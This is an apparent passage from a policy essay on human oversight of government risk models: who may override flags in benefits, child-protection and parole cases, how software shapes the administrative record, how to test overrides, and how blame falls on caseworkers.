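Until 2023, caseworkers in Sweden needed a committee's approval for some overrides. If the benefits officer worked under such a rule, she couldn't reject a flag herself, and the committee would see only the cases she brought to it. Nobody with the power to reject the 98% of flags she accepted would have looked at those claims. The ICO's draft seems to rule out this arrangement, because under it the person involved in each decision should have the authority to change it. An agency could avoid the problem by letting her decision take effect unless a supervisor reads the file and overturns it.

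### Reasons and records

The most demanding rule on records, in the ICO's draft, requires organisations to record how a person was involved in each decision, including when that person agreed with the model. IPIC, the Home Office's immigration tool, prompts officials for an explanation only when they reject its recommendation. If the benefits officer's agency copied that design, it would have explanations for the 2% of decisions in which she clearly exercised judgment, but none for the 98% in which a court might doubt that she had.

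The AI Act mostly requires records about the machine. Agencies must keep the logs that a high-risk system generates automatically, generally for at least six months. These could show when the officer opened a file and when she clicked, and a usual gap of nine seconds would suggest that she barely reviewed the files. The logs wouldn't show her reasoning. An appeal may take longer than six months to reach a judge, and an agency that kept the logs only for the minimum period would have deleted them by then.

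Claimants have separate rights to an explanation. Under Article 86 of the AI Act, a person significantly affected by a decision based on a listed high-risk system can ask what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Canada's directive requires a meaningful explanation when a decision denies someone a benefit, and at the higher impact levels the department must provide it even if no one asks. In April 2026 the Dutch regulator opened a consultation on a draft about explaining automated decisions, according to PPC Land. To explain a decision honestly, the agency would have to tell the claimant whether the officer checked anything herself, which it can do only if she kept a record.

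### When the software writes the record

American courts usually judge an agency's decision by the administrative record, the file of evidence and explanations the agency relied on. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) argues that when officials are required to use software, it can determine what goes into that record and therefore what a judge can question.

The main example is eCAT, which examiners at the Social Security Administration must use when they first decide a disability claim. The software uses screens and compulsory fields to take the examiner through the five steps set out in regulations, then generates a standard explanation from the answers. Judges later review that explanation. If the screens have no place for a line of reasoning that the law allows, the explanation won't include it, and the judge has no reason to ask about it. The claimant can't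 challenge the omission either, because nobody knows that the examiner might have considered that reasoning.

Talbert's evidence that this has changed outcomes is weak for eCAT. In one update, the agency stopped examiners from using rule 204.00 to decide a claim. But its stated aim was to prevent inadvertent use, so the software may only have enforced existing law.

The second, stronger example is a tool that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses to recommend whether to detain people. ICE removed "release" from the possible recommendations, and Talbert cites a study estimating that this halved the number of releases. ICE did this by changing its software, whereas Kentucky's legislature had to pass a law to make release the recommended outcome for most defendants.

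US agencies must normally publish a proposed rule and invite comments before they adopt it, if it will bind people. Talbert thinks this should apply to software that meets three conditions:

1. Officials must use it for decisions about benefits, liberty or other protected interests.
2. It limits the lines of reasoning the law would otherwise allow, in every case.
3. Its output becomes part of the official record that courts review.

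Agencies would object that the law exempts rules about internal procedure, and that a form merely organises an examiner's work. Talbert answers that an examiner can't adjust the software to suit a case, however unusual. That answer is convincing for ICE's missing option, but less so for a system with a text box where the examiner can write whatever she likes. Even then, a busy examiner may not use the box, and a reader may not notice what she wrote. Where the three conditions hold, Talbert also wants agencies to disclose which options the software blocks, the order of its questions and which parts shape the official record, though they wouldn't have to publish the code.

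The benefits officer could face the same difficulty if her screen let her reject a flag for only three reasons: the model has the wrong person, the claim is a duplicate, or the claimant has already repaid the money. Suppose a claimant's income jumped in March because an employer finally paid wages owed from the year before, and the benefit rules exclude such payments. The officer knows this, but the screen doesn't offer it as a reason, so she can either pick a false one or accept the flag. If she accepts it, the file will show that a trained officer reviewed the claim and confirmed the overpayment, and a judge who reads it on appeal will find nothing about the wages. A fourth option marked "other", with space to explain, would let her reject the flag and record the real reason.

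## Proposals for who should decide and who should answer for it

The laws on human oversight mostly require someone to have real power over the result, but let agencies decide who. Six proposals cover most of the options. The case of the nine-year-old from the sample training session shows how they differ. The model's estimate of the family's risk is 24%, above the county's 10% threshold, but the caseworker wants to close the referral because a grandmother is now at home every evening.

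| Proposal | What happens to the referral |
|---|---|
| The caseworker always prevails | She closes it |
| The model prevails unless a listed fact is missing or wrong | She closes it if "new adult in the home" is on the list |
| A second official settles disagreements | Her supervisor reads the file and decides |
| Authority depends on the type of case or the model's confidence | The investigation goes ahead, because 24% is well above the threshold |
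| Overrides only towards the less harmful error | The investigation goes ahead, because she may add visits but not cancel them |
| No tool until the agency shows that people can oversee it | She decides without a score, unless the county has that evidence |

Choosing between these rules would be easier if agencies knew how often decisions like hers are right.

### A test for overrides

In this county, an investigation that prevents harm does nine times as much good as a needless one does damage. Suppose caseworkers close 100 referrals that the model flagged for investigation. Overriding the model is the better choice if fewer than 10 of the 100 children come to harm that an investigation would have prevented.

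If the figure is 6%, the county gives up 54 units of benefit (6 × 9) and avoids 94 units of cost, for a net gain of 40 units. If the figure is 20%, it gives up 180 units of benefit and avoids 80 units of cost, for a net loss of 100 units.

The test counts only preventable harm. If 20 of the 100 children come to harm but a visit would have helped only six, the overrides are still worthwhile. The test also needs many cases. Six in 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 13%, while 60 in 1,000 narrows the range to roughly 5% to 8%.

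### Outcomes the agency can't see

The county can find out what happened to the 100 children, but not what would have happened if someone had visited. This is the selective labels problem again, but a low count is still informative. If six of the 100 children came to any harm, visits can't have prevented more than six cases, so the overrides pass. If 20 did, the county can't tell whether the overrides pass, because visits might have prevented five cases or 18. Even a low count is reliable only if the record of harm doesn't depend on the agency's visits, since an agency finds less harm in homes it never enters. The Larimer trial avoided this problem by using hospital data.

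Overrides that make the response stricter are harder to judge, because the response may prevent the predicted outcome. In *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) studied 8,352 parolees in Georgia, where a score from 1 to 10 leads to a recommendation of standard, high or specialised supervision. All had scores near the cutoffs between levels. Within three years, 62% of parolees had a new arrest when officers followed the recommendation, compared with 55% when officers chose a stricter level. Assamidanov and Powell, who rely on the random assignment of officers to parolees, attribute the lower rate to the supervision. An auditor might instead conclude from the same figures that the officers had picked the wrong people to watch more closely.

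That doesn't prove the officers chose well either, because closer supervision might have helped anyone who got it. But if supervision does help, that may also explain some of the evidence that overrides make risk levels less accurate. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* reports that staff in Ontario overrode 15.4% of ratings, raising the level in 94.1% of those cases, and that the adjusted levels predicted worse. *Clinical Overrides With the YLS/CMI* (Parent et al., 2022) cites similar findings for a youth assessment tool that allows overrides only in exceptional cases.

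The problem is worst when officials use information that is missing from the records. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) can pin down the answer when the records contain everything that influenced the decision, but otherwise can only narrow it to a range. One way around this is to compare officials who get similar cases by chance, as researchers did with bail judges and Swedish caseworkers.

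A county could also randomise some visits to measure how much harm they prevent. Suppose caseworkers close 1,000 flagged referrals, and the county sends investigators to 200 of those families anyway, chosen by lottery, and leaves the other 800 closed. If 12% of the unvisited children come to harm and 7% of the visited ones do, visits prevent harm in about 5% of these cases, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. No child gets less protection than under the caseworkers' decisions, but 200 families get a visit that a caseworker thought they didn't need.

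An override shouldn't count if the official made it because of a legal duty unrelated to accuracy. In Colorado, teams can't investigate a complaint that doesn't describe abuse or neglect, however high the score. Suppose 30 of the 100 closed referrals were of this kind and accounted for 14 of the 20 preventable harms. The caseworkers' own choices then led to six preventable harms in 70 referrals, or 8.6%, which passes. The other 14 harms are a reason to ask whether the law should change. Overrides might also pass easily but break discrimination law, for example if caseworkers gave the benefit of the doubt only to white families.

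### The caseworker always prevails

The caseworker may be the only person who has both seen the score and spoken to the family or the caller. She can notice when a rule makes no sense in a particular case and can explain her decision afterwards. Leaving the decision to the tool can also make decisions worse, as *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* found when it compared the Wisconsin bail judge with the tool alone.

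However, most of the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city and most Swedish caseworkers did worse than the model when they overrode it. An agency that gives every official the final say accepts bad overrides as well as good ones.

Defenders of letting officials prevail can reply that requiring everyone to follow the model would also stop the minority who improve on it from overruling it. Angelova and colleagues argue that no single oversight policy is right, because a policy's effect depends on how skilled the officials are. They suggest learning from the best officials and constraining the weakest where teaching fails. This sensible proposal supports giving officials different amounts of authority rather than letting all of them prevail.

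### The model prevails unless a listed fact is missing or wrong

Under this rule, the agency lists the facts that justify an override, such as a mistaken identity, an adult who has moved in or out, or an event since the last data update. In all other cases, officials follow the model's recommendation. This limits overrides to the broken-leg cases, in which people have the best chance of improving on a model. The agency can also audit overrides easily by working out how often each listed reason was right.

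Nobody can list in advance every unusual fact that would justify overriding the model. A benefits claimant whose employer paid her overdue wages in March would lose her benefits if the list didn't mention back pay. Officials who feel sure of a case may also stretch a listed reason to fit it, which would make the audit unreliable.

An "other" option that needs a supervisor's approval deals with much of this. If the same unlisted reason repeatedly proves sound, the agency can add it to the list or, better, include the relevant fact in the model. The rule still seems a poor fit for decisions where the law requires officials to weigh things that no model predicts, such as whether an intervention is proportionate.

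### A second official settles disagreements

A second official can catch a caseworker's prejudice or bad day, and knowing that a colleague will read her reasons forces the caseworker to have them. But if only disagreements with the model go to the second official, nobody rereads the cases in which the caseworker wrongly agreed with it, and overriding the model becomes more work than agreeing. A supervisor who sees the score before judging the case also isn't really giving an independent opinion.

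An agency could fix these faults with a moderate amount of extra work. Along with the cases where caseworkers disagreed with the model, it could send the supervisor an equal number of randomly chosen cases where they agreed, and hide the score and the caseworker's decision until she has written down her own. If caseworkers wanted to close 200 of the county's 1,250 flagged referrals a year, she would have 400 files to read, fewer than two per working day. Agencies should probably choose the second official by her record rather than her rank, since experience didn't distinguish the better bail judges from the others.

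### Different authority for different cases

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) proposes dividing authority according to how much discretion a decision needs and how trustworthy the tool is. He considers a tool trustworthy if it is transparent and has passed rigorous tests for the task, with stricter tests where mistakes do more harm.

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
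|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy tool | Mainly or only people | Only people |
| More trustworthy tool | Mainly or only the tool | Mainly or only people |

In the cases labelled "mainly or only people" in the table, Green would allow the tool a role only as far as rigorous research shows that it helps.

Authority can also depend on how confident the tool or the official is. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, show mathematically that it can be better for a tool to make no recommendation in borderline cases, because its advice is worth little there and withholding it frees the official to use what she knows. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) reports a hiring experiment in which the best design was based on the assumption that advice would affect only the cases where the person was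 unsure. People who received that advice made better decisions than either people without advice or the best algorithm alone.

For a risk score, confidence has to mean distance from the threshold. A calibrated 50% is well above the threshold in a county that investigates at 10%. The county might withhold its recommendation for scores between, say, 7% and 14%, and give one for scores outside that range.

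The main danger of letting the model decide clear cases is that a score can be far from the threshold and still be wrong. When Allegheny's software read missing facts as zeros, some families with long histories got low scores that did not look borderline. If the model had decided those cases, the people who could have noticed the error would not have reviewed them. An agency that divides authority this way therefore needs people to check a random sample of the clear cases, and a rule that sends a case back to a person when important data are missing.

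Angelova and colleagues' findings suggest that agencies could also give more authority to officials with better records. But establishing one person's record would take hundreds of cases, and many caseworkers would leave before the agency knew how good they were.

### Overrides in one direction only

A low threshold, such as 10%, is a good argument for letting officials add investigations but not cancel them. Decisions to add an investigation then need to be right far less often than decisions to cancel one, so this rule allows the overrides most likely to do more good than harm. For punishments, where a needless sanction may be the worse error, the same reasoning would let officials be more lenient than the model but not harsher.

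Assamidanov and Powell's results cast some doubt on a ban on lenient overrides. When Georgia's officers chose a lower level of supervision than the tool recommended, the researchers found no significant effect on re-arrests. If there really was no effect, a ban would have used up officers' time without reducing re-arrests, though the study could have missed a modest increase. Ontario's staff overrode upwards 94% of the time without any such rule, so the rule would reinforce a habit they already have.

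People may also be too reluctant to correct a machine's harsh scores. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts student work with a deliberately wrong score and let them revise it. When the score was too harsh, the experts' final marks were 22% further from the correct one if the score was labelled as an AI's rather than a person's. Forbidding officials to lower risk scores would leave such errors uncorrected.

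Supporters can answer that in child protection an unnecessary visit is assumed to do less harm than a missed one. This holds only while the county has investigators to spare. Once they are fully booked, each added visit displaces one to another family, and the override helps only if the added family's case is the more dangerous of the two. A less rigid version would let the caseworker add a visit without approval and cancel one with a supervisor's agreement, so that decisive evidence that a family is safe could still prevent a visit.

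### No tool until the agency shows that people can oversee it

Green objects that the other proposals all assume people can tell when a model is wrong. He surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and manuals on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". He argues that the research supports none of these approaches. People tend to override the wrong cases, explanations don't help them much, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. In London, police officers judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

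Green also argues that oversight policies make flawed tools look acceptable. Officials can praise a tool for being more objective than people and then, when critics attack it, point to the people who supervise it. He says Austria's employment service did both, promoting its model as precise and defending it as only a second opinion.

The clearest example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a risk score called COMPAS at sentencing as long as it didn't determine the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and there is no reason to use one that may not change any.

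Green wants agencies to justify a tool before adopting it. They would have to show that the decision suits an algorithm, that the tool is trustworthy and that staff using it decide better than staff without it. The evidence would come from experiments, first with lay people and then with practitioners, and from monitoring once the tool is in use. The public or an elected body would then have to approve. He models this step on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's consent before they use surveillance technology.

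This proposal places the burden of proof on the right people, but Green's evidence supports it less directly than it first appears. Much of it shows that people who use an algorithm do worse than if they always followed it, not that they do worse than they did without it. Green accepts that algorithmic advice can make people's predictions more accurate. In Larimer County, teams constantly disagreed with the score, and the children still had fewer injuries. An agency that rejects a tool because staff override it badly may go back to making even worse decisions.

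Green could fairly reply that the Larimer trial is the kind of evidence he is asking for, and that an agency without a tool can still improve its decisions in other ways. But Larimer got its evidence by using the score on real families, which his rule would forbid until laboratory experiments had succeeded. An agency could instead get temporary permission to run a randomised trial, which would lapse unless the results were good. That would keep most of his safeguard without blocking the best way to find out whether a tool helps.

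Green's proposal also addresses whether a government should use a tool at all, which no override test can do. Some people object to police facial recognition however accurate it is, and Green notes that effective human oversight would only make such a tool harder to oppose. Because the question is political, a public vote is a better way to settle it.

### Who gets the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the human operator nearest to a failing automated system can take the blame for the failure, despite having had little control over the system. This protects the technology's reputation. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

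One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Newspapers blamed the operators who had shut off the emergency pumps. But the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, and the indicator the operators relied on was misleading. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with the pipe where the accident began. The operators made mistakes, but other people had made those mistakes likely.

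Elish doesn't think operators always get the blame. When a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. By the time the accidents became public, months of inquiries had traced them to the software. Operators are most at risk of being blamed just after a highly publicised disaster, before anyone has investigated.

Green describes a similar case from policing. Detroit officers arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers, and so did the police chief, who called their investigation "sloppy" and said facial recognition hadn't failed. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The officers should have checked the match, but the chief chose to give them a tool that, by his own account, was wrong 96% of the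 time. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) finds the same pattern in other industries, where suppliers disclaim responsibility for harm and point to the "human in the loop".

A caseworker can therefore get the blame whether or not she follows the score. If a child dies, she can be faulted for following a low score instead of using her judgment, or for closing a referral despite a high score in the file.

### Why unequal blame produces agreement

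The second kind of blame may be worse, because it comes with written evidence against her. McLaughlin and Spiess show what this does to decisions. Let the cost of a needless investigation be 1 and the cost of a missed case be 9, so that the right threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Now add an extra personal penalty, Δ, for missing a case that the model said to investigate. The caseworker's own threshold for such cases becomes

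1 / (1 + 9 + Δ).

If a mistake feels twice as bad to her when she has gone against the model's advice, Δ is 9 and her threshold falls to about 5%. She then investigates families whose risk she puts at 7%, although she believes the visit will do more harm than good. If a needless visit is twice as bad for her when the model advised against it, she won't investigate until she puts the risk at 2/11, or about 18%. In both cases she withholds private information because acting on it is dangerous for her.

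Albright's results from Kentucky fit this account, since judges became more lenient when they could point to a recommendation. A school therapist told *The New Yorker* that he would be unlikely to go against an AI system's warning that a student might be suicidal, because of his potential liability.

In *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy surveyed Americans about a judge who gives probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian. In the first two samples, people blamed the judge about nine points more on a 100-point scale if an algorithm had recommended probation than if the judge had decided alone. They blamed the judge about six points more than if the judge had decided alone when the algorithm had recommended against probation. The two increases weren't significantly different, and in a third sample neither was distinguishable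 from zero.

This is good evidence that the public doesn't treat an algorithm as an excuse. It is weaker evidence about the pressures on caseworkers, who mostly fear their managers. In the third sample, people with the most trust in experts blamed the judge who overrode the algorithm about 33% more than people with the least trust did, and managers who have just bought a model may well have high trust in experts. Allegheny's screeners worried about appearing not to use the tool, and would have done so whatever the public thought.

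### Making disagreement safe

The most direct remedy is a rule that officials who override the model should not face discipline merely because the case ended badly, provided they named a relevant fact, checked it and explained why it changes the risk. The rule should also protect officials who agreed with the model after reading the file, because otherwise officials would have an incentive to override it. Nobody seems to have tested such a rule in an agency. Requiring officials to check the fact prevents the rule from protecting careless staff, as it would if managers accepted any reason.

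Agencies also need records of cases where officials agreed with the model. Otherwise, an inquiry will have plenty of material on officials who disagreed but almost none on those who clicked "accept". A short note on a random sample of agreements would be enough.

Reviews should also start from a random sample of past decisions. If only a child's death triggers a review, reviewers will see only the closed referrals that ended in a death, and overriding a high score will always look foolish. Reviewers could judge the reasoning before learning the outcome.

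Finally, the people who choose the tool and its cutoff should answer for the errors that follow from those choices. In the invented county, the model leaves 200 of the 500 true cases unflagged every year. The managers could sign a statement of that expected number before the tool goes into use. When one of the 200 comes to light, an inquiry would start with the cutoff and turn to the caseworker only if she had overlooked something in the file. Green similarly wouldn't make staff immune, but he would reduce their share of the blame if leaders gave them a flawed tool or a task that people can't do.

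This shift in responsibility won't happen by itself. In an experiment that limited overseers to six, four, two or one possible action, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that people held the AI's developer no more responsible when the overseers had fewer choices.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a person who reviews 300 of an AI system's proposals a day and approves freezes on some customers' accounts. It argues that under the GDPR the organisation remains accountable for the freezes, even though she approved them. But no court has yet divided responsibility between the organisation behind such a system and the person who reviews its proposals. Until one does, agencies can settle part of the question themselves by stating in their disciplinary rules what they will and won't hold a caseworker responsible for.

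### Two kinds of reasons

A supervisor and the person affected need different explanations. The supervisor wants to know why the official departed from the model, so that the agency can check the reason and improve the model. The person affected wants to know why the agency made this decision about her and how to challenge it, and may not care whether the official departed from the model.

If the benefits officer rejects a flag because the claimant's extra income in March was back pay, her note to the supervisor should say that the model doesn't separate back pay from ordinary wages. The claimant keeps her money and needs no explanation. If the officer accepts the flag, the supervisor may need only a line, but the claimant needs to know which payment the agency counted, which rule makes it an overpayment, and what she can send to correct a mistake. A duty to give reasons only for overrides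 would therefore leave out the decisions that claimants most need explained.

"The system rated you high risk" is not an adequate reason for a suspension, because it gives the claimant nothing to dispute. Ozer and colleagues similarly argue that judges must be able to explain why an algorithm influenced them, not just repeat its result.

The two explanations may also need to differ in what they disclose. A hotline screener can tell her supervisor that a grandmother phoned with the decisive fact, but telling the parents this might expose the grandmother. The parents should still learn what the concern is and have a chance to answer it.
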